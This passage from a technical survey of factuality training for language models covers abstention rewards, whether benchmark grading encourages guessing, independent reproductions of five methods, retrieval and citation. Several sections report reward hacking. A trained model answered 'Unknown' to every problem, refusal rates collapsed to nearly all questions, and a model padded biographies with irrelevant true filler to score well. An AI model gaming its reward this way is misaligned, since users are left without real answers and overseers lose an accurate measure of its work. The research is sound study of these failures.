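|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards gave similar results on every model, and only Llama improved much with either. On biographies, the binary reward raised Qwen3-8B's F1 only from 39.9 to 40.1. If we take 20 supported claims as a full answer, the F1 calculated from Chen and colleagues' claim counts for the same model rises from roughly 35 to 51. Using F1 therefore doesn't explain the disagreement between the two experiments, although they also checked claims in different ways.

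### When a guess pays

As Kang and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment showed, the reward affects whether an unsure model guesses or abstains. Let a correct answer earn $a$, a wrong one $w$ and an abstention $s$. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, guessing has the higher expected reward when

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,w > s, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{s-w}{a-w}.$$

| Scoring rule | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Guessing pays when $p$ is above |
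|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision term, one claim | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy with a penalty of 3 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Binary reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | never |

The Meta researchers' relevance term can change this slightly. If the judge gives its bonus of 0.1 to an abstention but not to a guess, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when $p$ is above 0.2. In a long answer, the model can also leave out a doubtful claim without refusing to answer.

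Taken alone, the binary reward would favour refusing every question, since "I don't know" contains nothing to contradict. The KL penalty discourages this because the starting model seldom abstained. The table shows how Qwen3-8B's short answers changed, with figures derived from Chen and colleagues' results on PopQA, a set of trivia questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
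|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA, after | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA, before | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA, after | 44% | 28% | 28% |

Most of the new abstentions replaced wrong answers. When Chen and colleagues told the model to answer every question, its accuracy on both tests was slightly higher than before training, so training had not erased the facts. But the trained model would rank lower on both tests on a leaderboard based only on accuracy, and higher if even a quarter of a point were deducted for each wrong answer.

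Other researchers give a smaller reward for abstaining. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search the web, bases this reward on how often the model could answer each question before this training. The reward for refusing is 0.7 if the model was right 30% of the time, and 0.2 if it was right 80% of the time. A further penalty adjusts these rewards across each training batch. For questions that lack necessary information, *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what is missing. It penalizes refusing an answerable question.

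Training can still produce a model that gives the same response to every prompt. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes an earlier GRPO experiment in which a model learned to answer "Unknown" to every problem in one of two deduction tasks.

### Does ordinary grading teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that guessing persists because most tests reward it. Their account begins with pre-training, where a model has to learn each birthday individually because no general pattern predicts it. They prove that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a model whose probabilities match the data should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

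Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but accuracy scores give no credit for doing so. A model that always guesses when unsure will score higher on average than one that has the same knowledge but abstains. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model as the grader and may score an abstention below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

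They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, so guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, calls tests that state their penalties "open rubric" evaluations. It recommends adapting existing benchmarks this way, because specialised hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards.

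One reply is that benchmarks can cause guessing only if developers choose training methods that raise benchmark scores, and the 2025 paper has no experiment that measures this effect. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to human feedback as another source of hallucination, because raters prefer answers that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the incentive argument to reward models and judges that favour long, confident answers. If these supply the training signal, changing the public benchmarks would leave much of the incentive in place. In support of this concern, Chen and colleagues found that long answers became less accurate when the reward was a judge's overall score.

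*The System Hallucination Scale* also describes a more pessimistic reply, a proof that no language model can match a computable "ground truth" on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a system that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never states a falsehood but still fails to give the right answer to most questions.

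Abstention is also a poor fit for long answers, where a model can get some parts right and others wrong. In *Only Say What You Know*, abstention training lowered Qwen3-8B's average F1 from 65.6 to 30.2. The paper's method, which instead trains the model to mark each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable and base its answer on the reliable steps, raised F1 to 69.1. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis treats an answer with one falsehood the same as an answer with many, and that a model can indicate uncertainty in other ways, such as by hedging or leaving out a detail.

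Search doesn't remove the incentive either. When a search finds nothing useful, ordinary accuracy still rewards a guess.

### Judges that search before choosing

The judge that compares answers can also be given retrieved evidence, so that it can weigh factual errors alongside other qualities. Its choices can then serve as preference labels for DPO or a reward model.

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built such a judge. A language model first decides whether web search or running code would help. If so, the judge receives the results before it chooses. Otherwise an ordinary judge chooses.

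To test it on facts, they had GPT-4o mini write pairs of long answers and then inserted errors into one answer of each pair. The table shows how often GPT-4o judges preferred the other answer, where guessing would give 50%:

| Judge's instructions | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 63% | 81% |
| Write an answer first, then compare | 78% | 80% |

Better instructions alone gave most of the improvement. Human annotators chose the right answer about 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie. Tools gave mixed results on mathematics problems. The experiment measured only the judges' choices, so it doesn't show whether training on those choices would produce a more accurate policy.

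The fact-checking tool also relies on a language model to interpret what it finds online and does not separately check the websites. *OpenFC* (2026) trains a fact-checking model to search more effectively. The model receives up to 1 point for a correct verdict and up to 0.15 for using the search tools sparingly, so it gains little by stopping before it has enough evidence.

### The cost of checking

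Evidence checks add a lot of time and computation to training, which needs thousands of them. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer. The Meta researchers reduced this to under five seconds by running many steps in parallel, but the checker needed 32 high-end graphics processors in addition to the 40 used for GRPO. Chen and colleagues checked the whole answer in a single comparison, which allowed two to four times as many checks as VeriScore in the same time.

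*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces searches during training with checklists prepared in advance and a trained reward model. When the steps ran one after another, scoring took 57 seconds, while VeriScore took 235 seconds and about 33 searches. The preparation took 20 hours, but developers can reuse the results in later training runs.

Asking a model for a factuality label without any search takes even fewer resources. Chaduvula and colleagues used such labels from GPT-4o mini to correct their preference pairs. Their full method also gave extra weight to pairs with one factual and one hallucinated answer. Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%, but GPT-4o mini also graded the results, so any false claims it failed to recognise would have been missed in both the training labels and the evaluation. On an outside test, multiple-choice questions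 from TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5%.

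## Whether factuality training survives independent reproduction

Most of the published gains from factuality training come from the teams that invented the methods, each using its own models, questions and scoring. Amatya and colleagues repeated five of these methods, first in each team's original setting and then on one model with one set of tests. None of the five reproduced in full, and on the shared tests none substantially improved on the untrained model. However, the reproductions were often much smaller than the originals, and the automatic scores are unreliable enough to affect both sides of the comparison.

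### The five methods

Lin and colleagues' remedy, FLAME, trains a model on its own answers to factual questions and then adds factuality pairs to DPO. The method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO, rewards precision and relevance.

*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) labels whole answers and single sentences as good or bad, so it doesn't need paired examples. A sentence counts as good only if a checker finds support for every claim in it. The method raised the F1@100 of Gemma 2B, a small open model, from 61.7 to 86.5. Precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%, while claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135. Unsupported claims per answer therefore rose from about 15 to about 28.

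Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, train models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. The model also earns up to 1 point for the share of claims in its reasoning that reference texts support, and gains or loses a point for its format. The team tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. After training, wrong answers fell from 78% to 58% and refusals rose from 20% to 41%, but the number of correct answers stayed at five.

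Checking the reasoning contributed little to this. Wrong answers fell to 61% with only the format and correctness terms, but made up 81% with only the format term and the reasoning check.

In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) first estimate whether a model knows the answer to a question. They sample six answers, measure how often these are right and how closely they agree in meaning, and describe the result in words in the prompt. The reward depends on both this estimate and correctness. A second model then corrects the answer using passages from Wikipedia.

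### Each method in its original setting

| Result | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, precision on biographies | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| FLAME, helpfulness win rate | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, change in F1@100 after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, accuracy on the SimpleQA questions it answered | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
| FactGRPO, precision on biographies | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
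| FAITH, precision gain without the correction step | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Amatya and colleagues reproduced FLAME's factuality gain, though its lead over ordinary preference tuning was smaller than in the original. Contrary to the original claim, they found that FLAME reduced helpfulness. Some of this loss appeared before DPO, when the ordinary SFT model won 26.1% of comparisons against a baseline and FLAME's SFT model won 19.3% against the same baseline. Because they used substitute reward models and a newer judge, they can't say how much of the shortfall comes from the method.

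The FactAlign model that Huang and Chen released did better than the one Amatya and colleagues trained. It beat Llama 3 8B by 2.7 points of F1@100, compared with the 7.3 points Huang and Chen had reported. It made 19% fewer unsupported claims than Llama 3 8B and 6% more supported ones.

The reproduction didn't use the general preference data included in the original recipe. Huang and Chen had already found that without this data, their gain disappeared and the model often repeated itself. In the reproduction, answers became 16% shorter and repeated sentences less often. But they contained more claims per 100 words, and unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones, so shorter answers don't guarantee fewer false claims.

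KnowRL's headline gain in accuracy reproduced, but only the questions a model attempts count towards the score, and the model refused far more of them after training. Before training, it refused 10% of 500 questions and answered nine of the other 449 correctly (2.0%). The released model refused 93% and answered two of the other 35 correctly (5.7%).

Ignoring its other terms, the reward favors guessing over refusing only when the chance of being right is above two thirds. Four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs ended with the model refusing at least 97% of the time. A fifth, which used the paper's lower learning rate and its supervised first stage, ended with the model refusing 0.2% of the time. The same reward can therefore produce a model that almost never or almost always refuses, depending on settings unrelated to facts. *To Answer or to Abstain* reports a similar collapse in models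 that search the web. When training started without a supervised stage, a refusal reward of only 0.05 led to refusals 99.9% of the time.

FactGRPO achieved about a tenth of the published gain in precision, with about a tenth as much reinforcement learning. The number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.1 to 10.9, whereas the original reported a rise.

The reproduction of FAITH left out the correction step because its training data was not available at the time. The published gain was about 10 points with that step and 1.2 without it, so most of FAITH's improvement seems to come from looking facts up when the model answers. The reproduced model also almost never refused to answer, although the method classified 17% to 56% of the questions, depending on the dataset, as unknown to the model.

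### One model and one set of tests

Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used SimpleQA and TruthfulQA for short answers, and biographies and Alpaca Fact for long ones. They checked the claims in the long answers with VeriScore.

| Model | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, wrong | TruthfulQA, correct | Biographies, supported claims | Biographies, precision | Alpaca Fact, precision |
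|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 15.4% | 41.6% | 12.0 | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 42.4% | 10.6 | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 43.5% | 11.7 | 34.3% | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 40.3% | 11.3 | 28.1% | 58.2% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 10.1 | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 17.0% | 0.4 | 37.4% | 10.1% |

The untrained model, meaning the one without factuality training, declined 81% of the SimpleQA questions. FactGRPO declined only 41%, and per thousand questions it gave 18 more correct answers and 380 more wrong ones than the untrained model. FLAME declined slightly more questions than the untrained model and gave fewer wrong answers, with almost the same number of correct answers.

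Only two improvements were statistically significant, and both appeared after a language model had removed claims that didn't address the prompt. FAITH's precision on biographies was then 37.2%, compared with 28.3% for the untrained model, but its biographies were about three words long. FactGRPO's F1 on biographies rose from 32.5 to 34.2, but this gain was no longer significant when the researchers raised the number of supported claims required for a full answer from 20 to 23.

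The large losses on TruthfulQA came from the supervised stage. FactGRPO's accuracy was already 23.6% before reinforcement learning began, and FAITH's was 16.5%. The stage after supervised training changed short-answer accuracy by no more than 0.7 points in any of the methods. Amatya and colleagues conclude that scoring new answers during training or using a fixed set of preferences makes little difference. But if neither kind of training changed the model much, the experiment is a weak test of the difference between them.

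### What the rewards encouraged

In 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at least one claim was true but irrelevant, which Amatya and colleagues call a filler claim. For example, when their first FactGRPO model, trained without the relevance term, was asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, it wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The precision term gave this answer 0.93. The relevance term would have added at most 0.1, so changing the subject would have lowered the reward only slightly.

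A second model was trained with the relevance term, and its reward also tended to rise with the number of filler claims in a biography.

These examples show that the reward can be exploited, but there is little evidence that training made filler more common. Every method that wrote long answers included filler in 36% to 46% of its biographies, and FactGRPO was at the bottom of that range. The untrained model's biographies contained about 1.4 filler claims on average, and FactGRPO's contained about 1.1. On Alpaca Fact, however, filler made up 25% of FactGRPO's supported claims and 20% of the untrained model's.

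After KnowRL training, the model's biographies became longer and less precise, with about 18.5 unsupported claims each instead of 15.6. KnowRL's reward was designed for short questions with a known answer. On open-ended prompts, the model never wrote the tags required by the format term, and the factuality term relied on Wikipedia page titles that these prompts don't supply, so only the verdict on the final answer was still informative.

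FAITH's supervised training shortened its average biography from 274 words to 3 because the training data consists of short answers to quiz-like questions. The average stayed at 3 words after reinforcement learning.

The researchers also scored every model's answers with every method's reward. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers higher than FLAME's own. FactGRPO's reward scored FactGRPO's answers highest, but only because all the others failed its format check. A rising reward is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless someone also checks the answers another way.

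### How reliable are the scores?

The tests have many of the same weaknesses as the rewards. VeriScore counted the bare title of a song as a supported claim about the singer, and it counted "was a community leader" twice because one version had a grammatical error. For the methods that wrote long answers, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca Fact. These drops are upper bounds because the filter was too strict. Human annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

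Some choices in the scoring formula matter more than the training did:

- **Answers without claims.** These count as zero precision. Leaving them out raises FAITH's precision on Alpaca Fact from 10% to 78%.
- **The length of a full answer.** Changing this from 5 supported claims to 29 lowers the untrained model's F1 on the same biographies from 44 to 33.
- **The source of evidence.** The 20-point drop in precision when Wikipedia replaces web search arises because the subject's article supports only two fifths of the claims that web pages support. The switch also puts FactGRPO significantly above the untrained model.

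The last result favours FactGRPO in a way the main comparison doesn't show. It doesn't prove that FactGRPO is more accurate, since a model can also score better on Wikipedia by sticking to the kind of facts that encyclopaedias include.

Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the evidence. When Ren and colleagues sampled five answers to each question with more randomness, instead of taking the single most likely one, the original model's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 78% to 62%. This drop is four-fifths as large as the 20-point drop they had attributed to training. KnowRL still gave fewer wrong answers than the original model under the new setting (48%), but it again got no more questions right.

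The human audit suggests that VeriScore underestimates precision. Where its annotators, two of the paper's authors who worked without seeing the automatic verdicts, agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. If those rates held for all claims, a measured precision of $m$ would correspond to a real one of

$$0.97m + 0.35(1-m) = 0.35 + 0.62m.$$

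The untrained model's 35% on biographies would then be about 57%. A measured gap of 10 points between two models would correspond to a real gap of about 6 points if VeriScore made mistakes at the same rate for both. That assumption is generous, because training a model on VeriScore's verdicts could change which mistakes VeriScore makes on its answers. The sample was also balanced between accepted and rejected claims and between relevant and irrelevant ones, so the error rates may not hold for ordinary answers. The two annotators agreed on only 78% of the claims, which limits how precisely anyone can measure VeriScore's errors.

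### The case for the original methods

Amatya and colleagues trained each method once on the common model, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. They also trained only small adapters, sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. All the training for the common comparison took about 140 GPU hours. FactGRPO had 400 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with about 3,700 in the original, and its reward barely changed. The researchers say this run shows the effect of using a tenth of the training budget and is not a test of the method itself.

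The short run doesn't explain everything. In the original work, the supervised stage alone raised precision from 25.9% to 36.5% on biographies and from 60.2% to 70.1% on Alpaca Fact. Amatya and colleagues used the same 3,000 released examples for that stage, but precision barely changed, going from 35.1% to 35.3% on biographies and from 61.8% to 61.6% on Alpaca Fact. The adapters may be the cause, or the tests may differ. The untrained model's precision on biographies was about 10 points higher in the reproduction than in the original, which suggests that the two tests don't measure quite the same thing.

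Adapters are a weaker explanation for KnowRL's result, since Ren and colleagues used them too. But they applied the method to models built to reason at length, unlike Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

There is a stronger case that the common tests were unfair to FLAME. FLAME is supposed to help by training a model on its own answers, but the tests trained Llama 3.1 on answers written by Llama 2 70B and by people.

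It is debatable whether the long-form tests were fair to FAITH. Dong and colleagues define their problem as giving short answers to factual questions, and a model trained only for that will naturally write poor biographies. But they also present FAITH as a way to make language models more factual in general, and Amatya and colleagues test it against that claim. FAITH also did badly on TruthfulQA, though its collapse to very short answers may have hurt it there as well.

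These objections weaken the conclusion that the methods don't work, but they are a weaker defense of the published gains, because a gain that depends on a particular data mixture, learning rate or test set is less useful to a developer applying the method elsewhere. The common tests could also detect fairly large effects. KnowRL's 7-point loss of precision on biographies was significant, so a gain close to FactGRPO's published 21 points should have been obvious.

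### Replies and other replications

Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five teams about differences between the papers and the released code. Only the FAITH team answered before publication. It supplied the missing data for the correction step and confirmed that the settings for Llama 3 were lost. None of the teams appears to have published a response.

The best independent evidence in favour of FactGRPO's type of reward comes from *Only Say What You Know*, which used it as a baseline for its own method. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same family and size of model that Amatya and colleagues used, F1 rose from 48.2 to 55.0 on biographies and from 71.6 to 75.6 on Alpaca Fact. Amatya and colleagues found rises of about one point on each, neither significant. Researchers have little reason to exaggerate a rival method's gains, so this result deserves some weight. The gains may partly reflect the extra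 supervised training that the Llama model received to make it reason before answering.

The same experiment found no such gain on biographies for two of the three Qwen3 models. F1 fell from 35.3 to 32.0 for the 4B model, stayed at about 40 for the 8B model and rose from 43.5 to 47.7 for the 14B model. The reward can therefore work outside the laboratory that designed it, but not reliably. A full-length run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that trains all the weights and uses several random seeds would show whether Amatya and colleagues' null result comes from their small training budget.

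## Retrieval and citation when the model answers

Most of FAITH's published gain came from looking facts up in Wikipedia after the model had written its answer, not from training. Retrieval can supply facts that a model never learned, and developers can update the documents without retraining the model. In Lin and colleagues' pilot study, Llama 2 7B wrote much more accurate biographies with Wikipedia passages in its prompt, but nearly half the claims still lacked support. The search may not have found the right passage, or the model may not have used it, and these problems need different fixes.

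### From a question to a cited answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents and adds them to the prompt before the model writes. Suppose a user has been asking about the Harwick lighthouse and now types "How tall is it?" The system first has to write a query that makes sense outside the conversation, such as "Harwick lighthouse height". It then searches a collection of short passages. Keyword search finds passages that share words with the query. Dense retrieval turns the query and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Dense retrieval can therefore find a passage that contains "31-metre tower" but not the word "height".

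A slower model often reranks the retrieved passages by reading each one together with the query, and the top few go into the prompt. The language model writes its answer from these and cites the passage each sentence relies on. An entailment model or a judge can then compare each sentence with its cited passage.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave the method its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. One version of their system computes the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as a sum over the $k$ best passages:

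$$p(y\mid x) \approx \sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p_\eta(z\mid x)\,\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_i\mid x, z, y_{1:i-1}).$$

The retriever, with parameters $\eta$, gives each passage $z$ a probability. The generator, with parameters $\theta$, then gives a probability to each of the answer's $N$ tokens, based on the question, that passage and the tokens so far. Suppose three passages have retrieval probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the generator gives "31 metres" a probability of 0.9 with the first passage and 0.1 with each of the others. Weighting these by the retrieval probabilities and adding them gives the answer a probability of $0.63 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.66$. If the top passage described a lighthouse in another town, the model would still give the wrong height a probability of 0.66.

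Training on questions and answers can improve the retriever as well as the generator, because it raises the probability of retrieving passages that make the correct answer more likely. This means nobody has to label the right passage. When the system wrote quiz questions, human evaluators judged its text more factual than that of a similar model without retrieval in 42.7% of pairs and less factual in 7.1%. Most current systems put several passages into one prompt instead of summing answer probabilities across them, which lets the model combine facts from different documents.

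OpenAI and DeepMind each used human feedback to train an early system that answered with evidence. For *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI trained GPT-3 to search the web through a text-based browser, collect quotations and write from them. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes DeepMind's GopherCite, which backed its answers with word-for-word quotations.

### An error budget

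A simple calculation shows how much each kind of failure matters. Let $r$ be the probability that the right passage reaches the prompt, $u$ the probability that the model then uses it to answer correctly, and $m$ the probability that the model answers correctly when the passage is missing. Its accuracy is

$$A = r\,u + (1-r)\,m.$$

The table uses invented values of $r = 0.8$, $u = 0.9$ and $m = 0.3$.

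| What happens | Share of questions | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right passage in the prompt, and the model uses it | 72% | Correct |
| Right passage in the prompt, but the model misuses or ignores it | 8% | Wrong |
| Passage missing, but the model knows the fact | 6% | Correct |
| Passage missing, and the model guesses badly | 14% | Wrong |

The system answers correctly 78% of the time. Perfect retrieval would raise that to 90%, and perfect use of the passages to 86%. The 6% of answers in the third row are correct, but no passage in the prompt supports them, so any citation attached to them is misleading. A test of citations would catch this problem even though the answers pass a test of accuracy.

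Retrieval can also lower accuracy. Suppose a model is right about a famous subject 95% of the time without search. If irrelevant passages mislead it, so that $m$ is only 0.5, accuracy falls to $0.72 + 0.10 = 82\%$. Retrieval is therefore most useful for the obscure facts on which preference-tuned models invented the most detail.

### When the passages don't contain the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separated questions by whether their retrieved passages held enough information for a definite answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro made this distinction with 93% accuracy on human-labelled examples. Google's small Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when it had no passages and 66.1% wrongly when it had insufficient ones. Even insufficient passages seem to have made it more likely to answer.

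One remedy combines the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its own answer, and has the model decline questions it seems likely to get wrong. Among the questions the models still answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10%.

In the error budget, suppose a detector catches 80% of the cases with a missing passage and wrongly flags 10% of the others, and that the system declines every flagged question:

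| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Decline flagged questions | 66% | 10% | 24% |

Wrong answers fall by more than half, but the model also loses correct answers on 12% of all questions. GopherCite had the same trade-off. Raters found its answers and evidence satisfactory on 80% of a set of questions that people had typed into Google, and the figure rose to 90% when the system declined the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest.

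Searching again can save some of those answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) builds a search loop into the program that checks answers on its test. A language model writes a query, reads up to five results, and decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, the model refines the query and searches again, for at most five rounds. A system that answers questions can use the same loop, but training that rewards only correct answers gives it no incentive to stop and admit failure. *To Answer or to Abstain* therefore gives a separate reward for refusing.

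### When the model ignores the passages

A model can have the right passage and still answer from memory, especially when the two disagree. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow the passage in these cases. They altered facts in passages so that the text contradicted what the model had learned. In each DPO pair, the preferred answer followed the altered passage and the rejected answer gave the real-world fact. Measures of faithfulness to the passages showed relative improvements of 35% to 280% across several open models, though the largest gains partly reflect low starting points.

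This training makes a model more consistent with its source, but not necessarily more accurate. A fully faithful model would repeat the Harwick museum notice's mistaken claim that people first landed on the Moon in 1968. Whether such faithfulness is desirable depends on the documents. If a hospital's current guidelines contradict what a model learned two years ago, the guidelines are probably right, but the model's memory may be more reliable than an anonymous web page.

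Training models to use passages faithfully can also worsen the problem that Joren and colleagues studied. For example, Pham and colleagues' models declined to answer less often after training, even when the passages didn't contain the answer.

### Does preference tuning weaken the use of passages?

If a judge rewards detail without checking it against the supplied text, a model could plausibly learn to add facts from memory to those in the text.

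In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked how often models followed a passage that contradicted their memory during instruction tuning, before any preference tuning. Reliance on the passage first rose and then fell, while scores on standard tests kept improving. They attribute the fall to training examples whose passages agree with what the model has already learned. A model can fit those examples without using the passage, so they teach it to rely on memory.

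*Dancing in Chains* (2024) found a similar conflict. Training LLaMA 7B to follow general instructions made it less faithful to supplied text. Training Vicuna 7B, which could already follow instructions, on tasks that required it to rely closely on a text made it worse at following instructions. Mixing the two kinds of data helped only partly.

Song and colleagues' summarisation experiment is the most direct test of how AI preferences affect faithfulness. Training on overall scores from an 8B judge made the policy less faithful to its documents, but training on those from a 70B judge made it slightly more faithful. Tuning for general preference therefore doesn't always reduce faithfulness. OpenAI's summarisation policy, trained with human feedback, was about as consistent with its source as the supervised baseline, as measured by Roit and colleagues' entailment model.

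Both tests used summarisation, in which the whole source is relevant and the task is to restate it. A search usually returns a mixture of useful and useless passages, and the model has to choose which to rely on. A judge given only the question and the finished answer can't tell whether the model chose well. As in summarisation, the remedy is to give the judge the passages and have it check individual statements.

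### Citations that don't support the sentence

Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they follow. If an answer has four factual statements and its citations fully support three of them, recall is 75%. If it has five citations and four of them support the statements they follow, precision is 80%.

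*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) reports a human evaluation of citations in four commercial search products. Citations fully supported 51.5% of the generated sentences (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Those products are long out of date, but the measures remain useful.

Asking a judge to label every citation is one way to train a model to cite better. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the judge and measures what happens to the model's own probabilities when part of the text is missing. Let $C$ be the full source text, $E$ the cited sentences and $R$ the statement the model wrote. The reward is

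$$\log p(R\mid E) - \log p(R\mid C\setminus E),$$

where $C\setminus E$ is the source with the cited sentences removed. If the statement has a probability of 0.5 given only the cited sentences and 0.05 given everything else, the reward is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. If the model cited the wrong sentences, the two probabilities could swap and the reward would be −2.3.

The researchers used this reward to choose among sampled citations and to build preference pairs for SimPO. Together, these raised citation F1, which combines precision and recall, by up to 5.3 points on a test of question answering over long documents. The reward should be a weaker signal for facts the model already knows well, because deleting the source barely changes the statement's probability.

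### Correcting an answer after writing it

Another approach is to look for evidence after the model has written its answer. *RARR* (2022) generates questions about each part of the finished text, searches the web for answers, and checks whether the evidence agrees with the text. If it doesn't, a language model edits the statement and leaves the rest alone. *RARR* measures how much of the original is preserved as well as how much has support, because a system could score well on support alone by deleting everything doubtful.

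FAITH's correction step is a more recent example, though it has not had the same independent test as the rest of the method.

A reviser also acts on the checker's mistakes. Suppose a checker rejects 8 of the 20 claims in an answer, and about a third of its rejections are wrong, as with VeriScore. Deleting all eight claims would remove about five errors and three correct facts. Replacing the claims instead could save the correct facts, but only if a second search finds better evidence.

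Revision is particularly useful in a conversation because the model reads its earlier answers before writing the next one. Fan and colleagues found that 3–20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later answers. Correcting the first answer before the user replies would stop the model from copying those errors.

### Cited answers with and without web search

Language models with web search can now answer nearly all short factual questions. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and search reached 95.1% on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the questions may contain mistakes. They designed a harder benchmark, HalluHard, with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model adds two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. Every prompt includes a request for citations.

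For the first three subjects, the checker samples up to five claims from each answer. It searches for the cited source, reads the full text where possible, and checks whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails, so a true statement with the wrong source counts too. For programming, the checker looks for packages and functions that don't exist and passes or fails the whole answer.

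The table shows the hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both ways. GPT-5.2 used its reasoning mode.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
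| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by nearly a third for GPT-5.2. The rate fell most in research and medicine. It rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on law and Opus 4.5 on programming.

On the research questions, Fan and colleagues also separated the two kinds of failure:

| | Source missing or misidentified | Source doesn't support the claim |
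|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, both models usually cited real sources, but at least 45% of GPT-5.2's claims and at least 22% of Opus 4.5's cited a real source that didn't support them. This is partly because many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from their search results. Fan and colleagues think much of the gap between the models is due to GPT-5.2 citing research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopaedic pages.

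The checker's verdicts are fairly reliable. On about 120 claims from research answers, its verdicts matched people's on 97.0% of decisions about sources and 87.9% of decisions about support. The two human annotators agreed on 92.5% of decisions about support. Differences of two or three points between models could therefore be due to checking errors.

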